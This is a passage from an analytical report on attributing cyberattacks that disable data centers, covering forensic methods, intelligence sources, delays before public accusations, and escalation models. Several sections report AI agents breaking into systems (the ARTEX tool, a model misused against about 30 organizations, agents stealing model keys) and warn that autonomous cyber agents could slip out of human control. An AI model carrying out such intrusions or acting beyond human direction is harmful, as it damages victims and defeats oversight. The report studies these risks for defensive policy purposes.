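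Psychologists use the word *schema* for the organized knowledge that people have about a type of thing, such as a burglary or a cyberattack. A schema helps people understand a new event quickly, but Gomez points out that when an expected feature is missing, such as evidence of intent, they may assume it is there. People who see several data centers fail during a crisis and apply their schema for an enemy attack will assume there is an enemy with a motive. They then only have to explain how the enemy did it, and an engineer who hasn't yet found a cause can't contradict them.

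Events don't reliably correct these expectations. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, happened to survey the same Israelis immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already thought cyberattacks threatening felt significantly more threatened afterward, while those who had thought them harmless became more convinced of that. A minor outage could likewise confirm both a hawkish minister's fear of the rival and a relaxed colleague's faith in the engineers, leaving the cabinet more divided.

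Time pressure makes the problem worse. A tired official wants an answer, and blaming the rival is one that journalists, voters and other ministries will readily understand. An official who says "we don't know yet" will face the same question an hour later. Psychologists call this wish for a definite answer the need for closure. It could lead even officials who feel no particular hostility toward the rival to accuse it falsely, if no one has mentioned another suspect.

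### What holds officials back

Governments have sometimes resisted these pressures for a long time. In October 2000, suicide bombers rammed a boat full of explosives into the American destroyer USS *Cole* in the port of Aden, Yemen. The American government suspected al Qaeda, which had vowed to drive American forces out of Muslim countries. Lacking conclusive evidence, neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, as Pischedda and colleagues recount. The suspicion was correct, and al Qaeda attacked New York and Washington eleven months after the bombing. It is impossible to know whether retaliation for the *Cole* would have prevented those attacks, but the case shows why officials may fear being too cautious as much as they fear accusing the wrong party.

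Israeli leaders made a serious error of the same kind before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when they misjudged Egypt's abilities and intentions. Gomez uses the war as an example of what happens when mental shortcuts don't match reality. A government that remembers such a surprise is likely to become suspicious on little evidence, while one that remembers a false accusation may need much more, so the same evidence could lead two competent governments to different decisions.

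Knowledge of the subject may help. In the studies Gomez reviews, people with more expertise in computer security still used shortcuts, but their judgments came closer to those of an ideally rational person. He recommends more training for leaders. Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, also blame inexperience for exaggerated fears, but the 120 students they analyzed, all from outside computer science, were not very alarmed. After reading about a cyber operation against power plants, they rated how threatening cyberspace was at an average of only 5.5 on a ten-point scale where five was neutral. Experts also miss things, as the analysis of the RubyGems flood showed.

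Intelligence agencies can also slow the rush to blame a rival, because their analysts are used to stating how confident they are and separating what they know from what they infer. Pentagon officials showed similar caution during Solar Sunrise, though it helped that nothing had stopped working. But ministers can overrule or ignore their analysts, and an anonymous official can undermine the analysts' caution by talking to a newspaper on the first evening, as happened after the Vermont laptop alert, before they have written anything.

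### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which officials have to judge why a data center failed without being told the cause. RAND's players came closest, but they knew that someone or something had attacked. The survey participants had even less to work out, because the researchers usually gave them a suspect and a level of certainty. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which British and American participants judged a human and an AI system that had both contributed to hacking a bank account. The researchers told participants exactly what each had done, so the answers show how people divide blame once they know the facts.

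A better study would give officials the same outage with and without a crisis in the background. It would list an accident, criminals, a third state and a rogue AI agent alongside the rival, and ask officials for the probability of each as new evidence arrived every few hours. Some participants would hear the base rates first and others the political news. The study would need participants from several countries, including pairs of rivals, and enough of them to distinguish national tendencies from individual views. Senior officials rarely have time for this, and those who do may not want their answers published. Defense ministries may have run similar exercises in secret.

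## How investigators identify the culprit and how long it takes

Ministers can suspect a culprit within an afternoon, but engineers and analysts may need anything from an hour to several years to test that suspicion. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. Technical analysts find out how the intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. This last judgement is the least certain, because logs can record which program deleted a file but not why someone wanted it deleted.

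The analysts Rid and Buchanan consulted all distrusted fixed checklists, because a discovery at one layer often reopens a question at another. But an outage investigation nearly always has to begin by asking whether there was an attack.

### Ruling out an accident

*Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) separates the question of what an act was from the question of who committed it. It opens with a bank customer who can't log in and thinks it's an ordinary fault, until she reads in a headline a few days later that attackers had hit several of the largest banks.

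Engineers at the failed site can see more, and they usually check the power first. Battery systems and switches record the precise times of events, so the engineers can tell whether the electricity failed before the servers did. Temperature sensors provide a similar record for the cooling. To test for a software fault, engineers list the changes made shortly before the failure and reverse the one most likely to have caused it. If the service comes back, they have probably found the cause. They also compare work orders and door records with the time of the failure, in case somebody pulled out the wrong cable, and question the staff on duty. Investigators of the Illinois water pump failure in 2011 could have avoided a great deal of trouble by phoning the contractor involved.

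Investigators also need to contact suppliers. CERT Santé's *Indicateur sur l'origine des incidents déclarés pour le mois de novembre* (2025), a monthly count of computer incidents in French health care, attributes 67 percent of them to non-malicious causes. Many of the reports concerned an outage of the online service run by one company, WEDA.

Finding a physical fault doesn't rule out an attack. On the night of October 11, 2026, refrigerators and freezers began to warm up in shops across France. Attackers had reached the controllers through web pages, started endless defrost cycles and switched off the alarms, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. A butcher who found his meat spoiled would reasonably have blamed a broken thermostat. A breakdown became hard to believe only when about 700 sites had the same trouble on the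 same night. Data centers also use networked controllers for cooling, so engineers who find that the servers overheated still have to explain why the cooling stopped.

Stuxnet took much longer to recognize. The worm made Iran's centrifuges wear out over months, as faulty machines might. Rid and Buchanan note that an early version existed by November 2005, more than four years before its discovery.

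An employee may also have done the damage deliberately. Insiders were the most common culprits in the few successful cases of industrial control system sabotage known when Rid and Buchanan wrote. An employee with a valid password doesn't have to break in, so a search for an intruder may find nothing, and the engineers may conclude that somebody made a mistake.

### Saving the evidence

Some of the evidence disappears while engineers are still looking for the cause. A computer's memory holds its running programs, open connections and often the keys to encrypted files, and it goes blank soon after the power fails. Investigators can sometimes recover an intruder's commands from an infected machine's memory and see whether the intruder wanted something specific or was only looking around. A blackout erases those commands, along with any log entries that the machine had not yet written to disk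 or sent elsewhere. Many routers keep their recent logs only in memory, and rented cloud machines may have temporary disks that lose their contents when the machine stops.

Ordinary disks and copies of logs on separate servers normally survive a blackout, but repairs can destroy this evidence. The quickest way to restore a service is often to restart every machine or reinstall it from a clean copy, which erases the memory and may overwrite the disk. Hospitals can't wait while investigators examine thousands of servers. Investigators can instead copy the memory and disks of a few affected machines while the backup batteries last and let the engineers restore the rest. They then calculate a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so they can later show outsiders that the evidence is intact.

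If a foreign cloud company runs the site, it holds most of the useful records. It knows which administrators logged in, what instructions its control software carried out and what its own staff changed that day. Customers have records of only the machines they rent, and the electricity company has records of the supply. The host country's police can seize the servers, but they may get encrypted disks whose keys are in another country. The cloud company's security team is therefore usually the first to reconstruct what happened, and the host government may see only a summary.

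A host that wants records stored abroad can request them under a legal assistance treaty, but this often takes months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days in the meantime, but neither Russia nor China is a member. If the cloud company holding the records has its head office in the rival state, the host would have to get its best evidence from the country it suspects. If an AI agent carried out the attack, the company that runs the model is another foreign holder of evidence. Such companies' records settled the agent incidents of 2026.

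### Comparing tools, infrastructure and habits

Once investigators know that someone broke in, they look for features that match earlier attacks. They can seldom identify an attacker from one feature, because almost any feature can mislead.

Attackers often reuse the computers from which they send commands, to save money and effort, and investigators can use this to connect one intrusion to another. They may also find registration and payment records for a rented server, whereas a hijacked one leads them to an uninvolved owner. Reused code can connect two attacks if it is rare, but widely used code is almost no help. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available.

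Working hours are another clue. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' machines stopped requesting instructions at lunchtime, at night and on weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake and that a sophisticated attacker can fake language too, but they still consider language worth studying. Kaspersky's researchers linked a spying program called Careto to Spanish speakers partly because its files contained slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to know.

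Mistakes are often the best evidence. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group Anonymous, once forgot to hide his internet address before entering a chat room the FBI was watching. Investigators can also learn from unusual care. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, thought Stuxnet looked like the work of a team of Washington lawyers because it checked so thoroughly that it had reached the right target.

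Similarities between attacks don't prove that the same group carried them out. In 2021, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reported that intrusions through Centreon, a French monitoring program, had many similarities with earlier campaigns by Sandworm, a group linked to Russian intelligence. Estado de Minas' *Agência francesa de segurança cibernética revela supostos ataques de hackers russos* (2021) quotes Gérôme Billois, a French security expert, as saying that the resemblance didn't guarantee that Sandworm was responsible.

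Investigators sometimes have to identify a person before they can link a machine to an organization. A researcher at CrowdStrike noticed that someone using the name "cpyy" was involved in a series of intrusions, and registration records connected the name to Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs online in a folder named "office", and the researcher worked out from the buildings and military hats in them that the office was the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this case convincing because several independent sources support it, but they note that security companies disagree about how much weight to give such personal links.

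### What secret intelligence adds

Technical traces seldom reveal who gave the order. To find out, governments use intercepted calls, informants and satellite pictures. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence term *aperture* for the range of sources available to investigators. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. The FBI agents on the case were overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence officers then joined them and even checked old aerial images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Such sources allowed the investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

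Few governments could do the same. A host with a small intelligence service may have to rely on an ally that has its own quarrel with the suspect, or that will share its conclusion but not its evidence.

Analysts' expectations can still mislead them when they have better sources. Rid and Buchanan imagine the Saudi government discovering that a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Investigators in a mainly Sunni country might then assume that Iran, a Shia state, had directed the activists, even without evidence. Reports can also lose their caveats as they move up through a ministry. Officials can reduce both risks by asking what else would explain the evidence, or by having a second team analyse the raw material from scratch.

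### Stating how sure they are

Sherman Kent, a pioneer of American intelligence analysis, wrote in 1968 that "estimating is what you do when you do not know." Rid and Buchanan quote him to argue that governments should state attributions as estimates.

Some governments give fixed meanings to the words they use for likelihood. On the British scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. British authorities judged it highly likely that North Korean hackers were behind WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals in 2017. They judged it almost certain that the Russian military was behind NotPetya, a more destructive program released the following month.

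Confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a finding. In a 2018 guide to cyber attribution, the American intelligence agencies reserved high confidence for cases that leave no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial support for other explanations. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but significant information is missing. A low-confidence finding still names a culprit, and a minister who forgets the confidence level may treat the finding as settled.

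Private companies use the same words but may not mean the same thing by them. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not confirmed this and that China denied it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Anthropic did not reveal how it traced the campaign to China. The company may well have been right, since it could see the accounts involved, but nobody outside the company could check its reasoning.

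### From private finding to public accusation

A government can be sure of the culprit long before it says so. The six attacks below all ended in a formal accusation against a state. In 2014, hackers leaked Sony Pictures' files and wiped its computers before the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world in 2017. In 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The other two are an attack on German air traffic control and the French refrigeration attack.

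| Attack | Date of attack | Earlier private or unofficial finding | Formal public accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 (discovery) | American officials told reporters on December 17 | United States blames North Korea, December 19, 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | National Security Agency, moderate confidence, June 2017 | United States blames North Korea, December 19, 2017 | 221 days |
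| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | CIA, high confidence, November 2017 | Britain and the United States blame Russia, February 15, 2018 | 233 days |
| Viasat | February 24, 2022 | American officials told reporters in March | EU, Britain and the United States blame Russia, May 10, 2022 | 75 days |
| German air traffic control | August 2024 | Not public | Germany blames Russia-linked hackers, December 12, 2025 | About 16 months |
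| French refrigeration | October 11–12, 2026 | Not public | France blames Iran, November 9, 2026 | About four weeks |

The German dates come from CERT-EU. The third column gives only what leaked, so some agencies may have reached their findings earlier.

In the WannaCry case, about six months passed between the American agency's internal finding and the White House's accusation. The agency's confidence may have grown, but Washington also had to decide what it could reveal and which allies would join the accusation. The Sony accusation came much faster. According to a later *New York Times* report, American spies were already inside North Korean networks before the attack, so they had evidence that an ordinary investigator could not have collected.

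The time it takes to name a culprit also depends on who is making the accusation. Ukraine's security service accused Russia over NotPetya on July 1, 2017, four days after the outbreak and seven months before Britain and the United States did. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had seen similar attacks before. The accusation was correct, but other governments could not have known that from its speed alone.

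The delay partly reflects national policy. Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire (2025), in *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie*, describe how France for years generally declined to name the governments behind cyberattacks, even when the evidence clearly pointed to Moscow. President Emmanuel Macron announced a change in May 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), issued in July, concerns spying that had gone on since 2017. The refrigeration attack came three months later, and France attributed it within weeks. Visible sabotage creates more pressure to name the culprit than stolen email does.

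Officials can also imply blame without stating it. In October 2012, Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran's cyber ambitions a few paragraphs later. The press widely took this as blaming Iran, although he had offered no evidence of a link. Rid and Buchanan contrast his speech with the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers, which were more credible because they named victims and described stolen files in detail.

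They also argue that publishing evidence improves the investigation, because other experts can check it and add their own. An exposed attacker may reveal further clues while shutting down. The operators of Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, and a Chinese group that the company Mandiant exposed in 2013 went quiet for 41 days. Intelligence agencies usually worry more that publication would reveal information about their sources.

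Studying these delays properly would require many more cases. EuRepoC's database is a natural place to start because it records who attributed each operation and when. But an average calculated from it would make attribution look faster than it is, because it would leave out operations that nobody has attributed yet, and those may be the hardest.

### The refrigeration evidence

France's accusation against Iran shows how investigators build a case from individually weak clues. They found internet addresses that led to devices in Iran and traces of Persian in the attackers' infrastructure. The attackers had also used that infrastructure to search for Schneider Electric industrial equipment, with techniques the authorities associated with Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice* adds that the attackers used FOFA,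 a search engine for internet-connected devices, and that a propaganda outlet linked to the unit reported the attack on October 13.

A few words of Persian, the use of FOFA and a text about an attack written the day after it happened are all easy to fake. The match with the unit's earlier operations is stronger evidence, because a forger would have to know those operations well enough to copy them. The body that made the attribution includes ANSSI, the military cyber command and the intelligence services, and may have had evidence it did not publish. Iran denied responsibility, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

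Investigators did not extend the accusation to every similar incident, and the governments that investigated have not attributed the whole series to one attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* reports that the finding does not cover an attack on the French blood service in early November, and that similar attacks on shops in ten other European countries remained unattributed. Refrigerators had also failed at American military bases in August. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) noted in November that American officials suspected Iran, but the Pentagon had not said whether the failures were cyberattacks.

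### When many attackers share a tool

In July 2026, a Chinese security engineer released ARTEX, a program that takes a goal in plain language and directs several AI agents to break into computers. He said it was for authorized security tests. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with models from many companies. He took it offline on October 8 after reports of abuse, but by then others had made more than 12,000 copies of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

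An FBI alert of November 13 warned that many kinds of attackers were using ARTEX, including people with little technical skill, and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft linked one set of attacks to a group aligned with the Chinese state and another to a financially motivated group based in Cambodia. A host that finds ARTEX on its servers therefore can't tell from the tool alone whether the attackers are working for a state or for money.

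A hacking tool is weaker evidence against the rival when more of the other attackers use it. In the earlier invented example of three failed operators, the chance that the rival was responsible was 47 percent after engineers had ruled out an accident. Suppose they then find a tool that the rival uses in 60 percent of its operations. The chance that it was responsible rises to 98 percent if 1 percent of other attackers use the tool, but only to 52 percent if half of them do.

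The country where an AI model was made is also a poor guide to who used it in an attack. The FBI found that most attackers running ARTEX chose Chinese models, but mainly because these were capable and cheap and seemed to lack safeguards against such use. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on November 12 that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the French refrigeration attack. Freedom Bunker notes that he offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied it. Even if he was right, anyone can use such a model, so its origin would not implicate the Chinese government.

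Suspicions about breaches of American agencies rested on more than the tool, though the public evidence was thin. Officials told the *New York Times* that Chinese hackers had most likely broken into several government systems, including an unclassified CIA system. The newspaper also linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to Hindustan Times, the officials and experts whom the *New York Times* consulted thought that so many successful breaches at once were unusual and suggested that AI had made the work easier. But Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI alert neither connected ARTEX to these breaches nor attributed them to China, and that Microsoft's findings don't show that the same group was responsible. China rejected the accusation. American agencies may have had secret evidence, but the public reports make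 separate claims about a tool, a group and a set of victims, and don't prove that the three are connected.

Google was more cautious about an attack that its analysts believe was the first in which AI carried out every step. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the analysts linked the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian comments, but did not name a group or state. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and most people in Russia don't work for its government. Language was never conclusive evidence, and it is easier to fake now that AI can write fluent comments in whatever language its operator chooses.

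AI also makes an attacker's skill weaker evidence that a state was behind the attack. Rid and Buchanan counted Stuxnet's use of four or five *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers, among the features that left very few possible culprits. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a criminal group that used AI to build one. The scale of an operation is no better as evidence. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how an unsophisticated, financially motivated Russian-speaking actor used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

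Investigators may do better to study how attackers have set up their AI. Anthropic expects the techniques an attacker requests from a model to reveal less about how dangerous the attacker is, and the surrounding code, which lets the model carry out one stage after another, to reveal more. If the same custom-built system turns up twice, it may also help identify the group behind it. ARTEX makes this clue less useful because it supplies that code ready-made.

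The AI company's account records can also mislead investigators. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents that were stealing access keys to AI models and using them to search for more keys, at the owners' expense. If investigators ask the AI company whose account was paying, it will therefore name a victim of the theft.

### Noisy attacks and faster analysis

Automation also gives investigators more evidence. Google's analysts found that the automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month on decoy computers that it sets up to attract attackers. Researchers also learned where to look from control panels that attackers had left open to the internet.

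The same noise can hide the attack that caused an outage. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, repaired two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. With so many people trying them, an investigator who searches the logs after an outage is likely to find a hostile attempt, even if the cause was a failed cooling pump. One of the scripts that Google found deleted back doors left by rival attackers, so the last intruder may also have destroyed evidence of the one who caused the outage.

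AI can speed up the search through these records, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators. GovCIO Media's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations* reports that the FBI is expanding its use of AI to identify threats faster. Investigators still need to check the results against the original logs, because an AI system can overlook an entry or treat a planted clue as genuine.

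Rid and Buchanan expect the quality of attribution to fall when investigators have less time. Faster log analysis should ease that problem at the technical layer, but it can't recover memory that a blackout erased or make a foreign court respond sooner. It would also have done little to shorten the six months in 2017 between American officials linking WannaCry to North Korea and Washington accusing the country.

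## How delay and a wrong guess can lead to escalation

After a serious outage, a government may have to choose a response weeks or months before investigators can identify the culprit. Whether it should act on a suspicion depends on how strong the suspicion is and on the consequences of guessing right or wrong. A short calculation combines these factors and shows how fear and impatience can lead a sensible government to strike a state that did not cause the outage.

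### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the rival state is guilty. Let B be the host's gain from answering a guilty rival, for example by stopping the attack or discouraging the next one. Let C be the loss from striking an innocent one, which may hit back, while the real culprit escapes and allies lose confidence in the host. If the host retaliates, it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Counting inaction as zero, retaliation makes sense only if

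p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 1 and C is 4, the threshold is 80 percent. In the earlier hypothetical example of three failed operators, the probability that the rival was responsible was 31 percent in a quiet year and about 70 percent in a crisis, so the host should hold back in both cases.

Now suppose the leaders fear a second attack and think that retaliating would prevent it. B rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 57 percent, so the crisis estimate of 70 percent now exceeds it, even though the evidence against the rival is the same. If that estimate is accurate, hosts that act on it will strike an innocent state three times in ten.

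Fear of a second attack justifies raising B only if retaliation would stop that attack. Bombing the hackers' building would not remove programs they have already planted in the host's networks. A crisis also raises C, because a rival whose forces are on alert can respond quickly and forcefully to a mistaken strike. If C doubles to 8 while B is 3, the threshold is 73 percent and the host should hold back again. Leaders who focus on the second attack and overlook how a wronged rival would respond will raise B but not C.

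Both numbers also depend on the response. Expelling diplomats does less harm than a missile strike if the rival is innocent, and less good if it is guilty, so each option has its own threshold.

### What a week of waiting is worth

The formula compares retaliating with doing nothing, but the host can also wait for better evidence. For the fearful host, p is 70 percent, B is 3 and C is 4. Suppose that 2 of the 3 units of B come from preventing the second attack. Retaliating today has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.9.

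Suppose instead that an investigation would settle the matter in a week. If the rival is innocent, the host leaves it alone and loses nothing. If the rival is guilty, the host retaliates a week late, and retaliation is worth only 1 if the second attack has already landed, which has probability q. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × (3 − 2q), which is more than 0.9 as long as q is below about 86 percent. The host would thus do better to wait even if it thinks a guilty rival will probably strike again within the week.

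Investigations are seldom that decisive. If this one reached the right verdict only 80 percent of the time, whether the rival was guilty or innocent, waiting would be worthwhile only if q were below 48 percent. If the host learned nothing during the week, waiting would only leave it worse off. Ministers therefore need to ask investigators what they expect to learn and by when.

### When doing nothing is costly

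So far inaction has cost nothing, but voters may punish a government that looks helpless. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, put this pressure into a formal model. One state chooses whether to attack another, and the victim chooses whether to blame it. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame, because the victim can hit back or because exposure would damage it diplomatically, or it may not be. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, g. Blaming one that isn't vulnerable costs the victim C, since it has made a threat it can't carry out or has provoked the attacker further. Staying silent costs it n. If the victim can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, blame pays when

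v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

where v is the victim's estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable.

Losses from doing nothing don't change the probability that the rival is guilty, but they lower the probability at which a cabinet should retaliate. If B is the gain from striking a guilty state, C the loss from striking an innocent one and n the loss from doing nothing, the cabinet should retaliate when p is greater than (C − n) ÷ (B + C). With B at 1, C at 4 and n at 2, the threshold drops from 80 percent to 40. In the quiet-year example, the rival's probability of guilt was 47 percent once engineers had ruled out an accident. A cabinet under that much pressure would strike a state that was more likely innocent than guilty, because it would expect to lose 1.65 by striking and 2 by waiting. However, much of n falls on the ministers themselves, while the whole country bears C.

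This makes slow attribution dangerous even when the evidence doesn't change. Each day without card payments or hospital records increases n, which lowers the threshold toward the cabinet's existing level of suspicion.

Edwards and colleagues use the same costs to explain why some victims keep quiet. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack or accuse Israel. Accusing Israel without retaliating would only have made Syria look weak. In 2016, by contrast, growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Barack Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

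The model also shows how an accident or a third party can end a peace between two states. The host blames the rival and attacks it, and the rival then decides whether to attack in turn. If the rival is innocent, its decision is easier than the host's was, because it knows that it did nothing and may have little doubt about who struck it. It may be nearly 100 percent confident when it retaliates, even if the host was only 70 percent confident when it struck.

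Unequal skill at attribution can also lead to escalation. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a state that is bad at identifying attackers and doubts it can hurt them is likely to be attacked, so it may attack first because it has little to lose. They think peace would be more stable if both sides got better at attribution.

### From an outage to a confrontation

A host can start a confrontation without retaliating. After losing its data centers, it will probably put some of its forces on alert in case the outage is the first step of an invasion. A guilty rival would understand why, but an innocent one would see a hostile neighbor preparing for war for no reason it knew of, and would probably raise its own alert. The host might take this as confirmation of the rival's guilt, but it is almost no evidence of guilt, because guilty and innocent rivals would both do it.

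*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes this kind of spiral. Inadvertent escalation happens when one state does something it considers harmless but that crosses a line the other side considers significant. Johnson warns that a rival may mistake a threatened state's harsh rhetoric for unprovoked malice, without realizing that its own behavior prompted the rhetoric. A rival wrongly blamed for an outage would find this connection even harder to see, because its behavior had nothing to do with the outage.

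The search for evidence can also alarm the rival. The host's spies may break into the rival's military networks to find out whether it is responsible, and an intruder copying files can look much like one preparing to destroy them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes how a state could mistake such spying for preparation for an attack and strike first, with a cyberattack or conventional weapons. Pressure to shorten the attribution delay gives the host more reason to spy at the time when the rival is most likely to misread it.

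Confrontation can also spread to another theater, because a host often has no comparable target to hit in return. Edwards and colleagues point out that the United States had none in North Korea after the attack on Sony Pictures. A host with a strong navy and weak hackers might instead seize a ship in disputed fishing grounds. A guilty rival would recognize this as retaliation for the outage, but an innocent one would see a separate act of aggression and might send patrol boats, bringing armed crews into the dispute. Strategists call this widening *horizontal escalation*, and an increase in violence *vertical escalation*. RAND's players were considering horizontal escalation when they thought about the Taiwan Strait while still asking who had attacked Los Angeles.

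If the armed forces rent computing from the same provider as hospitals, commanders may lose planning tools when doctors lose patient records, and may conclude that somebody is trying to blind them before an attack. The most dangerous form of this problem is what strategists call *entanglement*, the mixing of nuclear forces and their communications with systems used for other purposes. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the physicist James Acton gives three ways in which a nuclear-armed state could wrongly believe that its deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack, malware could accidentally spread from non-nuclear systems to nuclear ones, or the state could blame its opponent for something a third party did. Leaders who thought they were about to lose their nuclear weapons might feel pressure to use them first.

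Shared infrastructure can also make the host's reply do more damage than the host intended. If the host shuts down a data center in the rival's capital as a measured reply, it may not know what else runs there. The rival's generals may find that they no longer receive reports from their air defenses.

A public accusation narrows the host's choices, because the government must then either act against the rival or explain why it hasn't. Edwards and colleagues include in C the damage to a state's reputation when it issues an ultimatum and fails to follow through. Private suspicion carries no such penalty. An official who only wants to sound firm on the first evening may therefore commit the cabinet to a response it has not yet discussed.

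Automation could remove even that discussion. Dubber and Lazar (2025) suggest in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that some states will want a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that retaliates without human input if an enemy destroys the country's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. Such a system may appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. But a severed cable or a botched update can also cut a country off, and a system that acts when nobody can be reached would have none of the stopping points that Kahn wanted in nuclear forces. A reply by AI agents under human orders could also go wrong. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that agents sent against real targets could slip out of control, damage bystanders' systems and provoke a direct military confrontation.

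### Why better detection can invite attacks

A government that is slow to retaliate may worry about looking weak to other states as well as to the rival. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this wider audience as several potential attackers facing one defender, with at most one attacker getting a chance to attack at a time. The defender then sees an imperfect sign of who attacked, such as the location of a server or the style of some code. The defender may detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or identify the wrong attacker.

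The defender gains y from punishing a guilty state and suffers a net loss of 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only if its belief in the suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y, which is the threshold formula with B = y and C = 1 − y. If y is 0.2, the threshold is 80 percent, as in the first example.

Attackers who know this watch one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender grows more suspicious of it after every incident and less suspicious of the rest, who can then attack at less risk. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Likewise, a host that always suspects its rival makes it easier for third states to attack without being blamed.

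A rival's bad reputation is a reason to suspect it, but it also gives others a reason to frame it. In the model, the states that others are most tempted to frame are those that are aggressive and easy to detect, identify and copy. Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags helps explain why the United States has often been reluctant to retaliate for intrusions traced to China.

In the model, detecting more attacks doesn't always make a defender safer. In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure of the culprit. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest all produce a sign that points to Israel. A Saudi attack may go unnoticed, look Israeli, or produce a sign that only Saudi attacks produce. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but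 the newly noticed ones produce the sign that previously came only from Saudi attacks.

| | Before | After Iran's detection improves |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran notices | 2 in 3 | All |
| Iran's belief that Israel is guilty when the sign points to Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's belief that Saudi Arabia is guilty when the sign points there | 100% | 50% |
| How often Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% | 100% |
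| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 100% |

The second sign no longer proves Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees that sign. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which makes the sign pointing to Israel less reliable as well. Iran ends up never retaliating, so it deters no attacks and suffers more of them than before.

Trying to be more certain about who is responsible can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States retaliates for some attacks that come from North Korean servers, then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. American officials are sure about attacks that contain the snippet, but they are now less sure that North Korea was responsible for attacks without it, so they retaliate for those less often. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter of its opportunities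 to a third.

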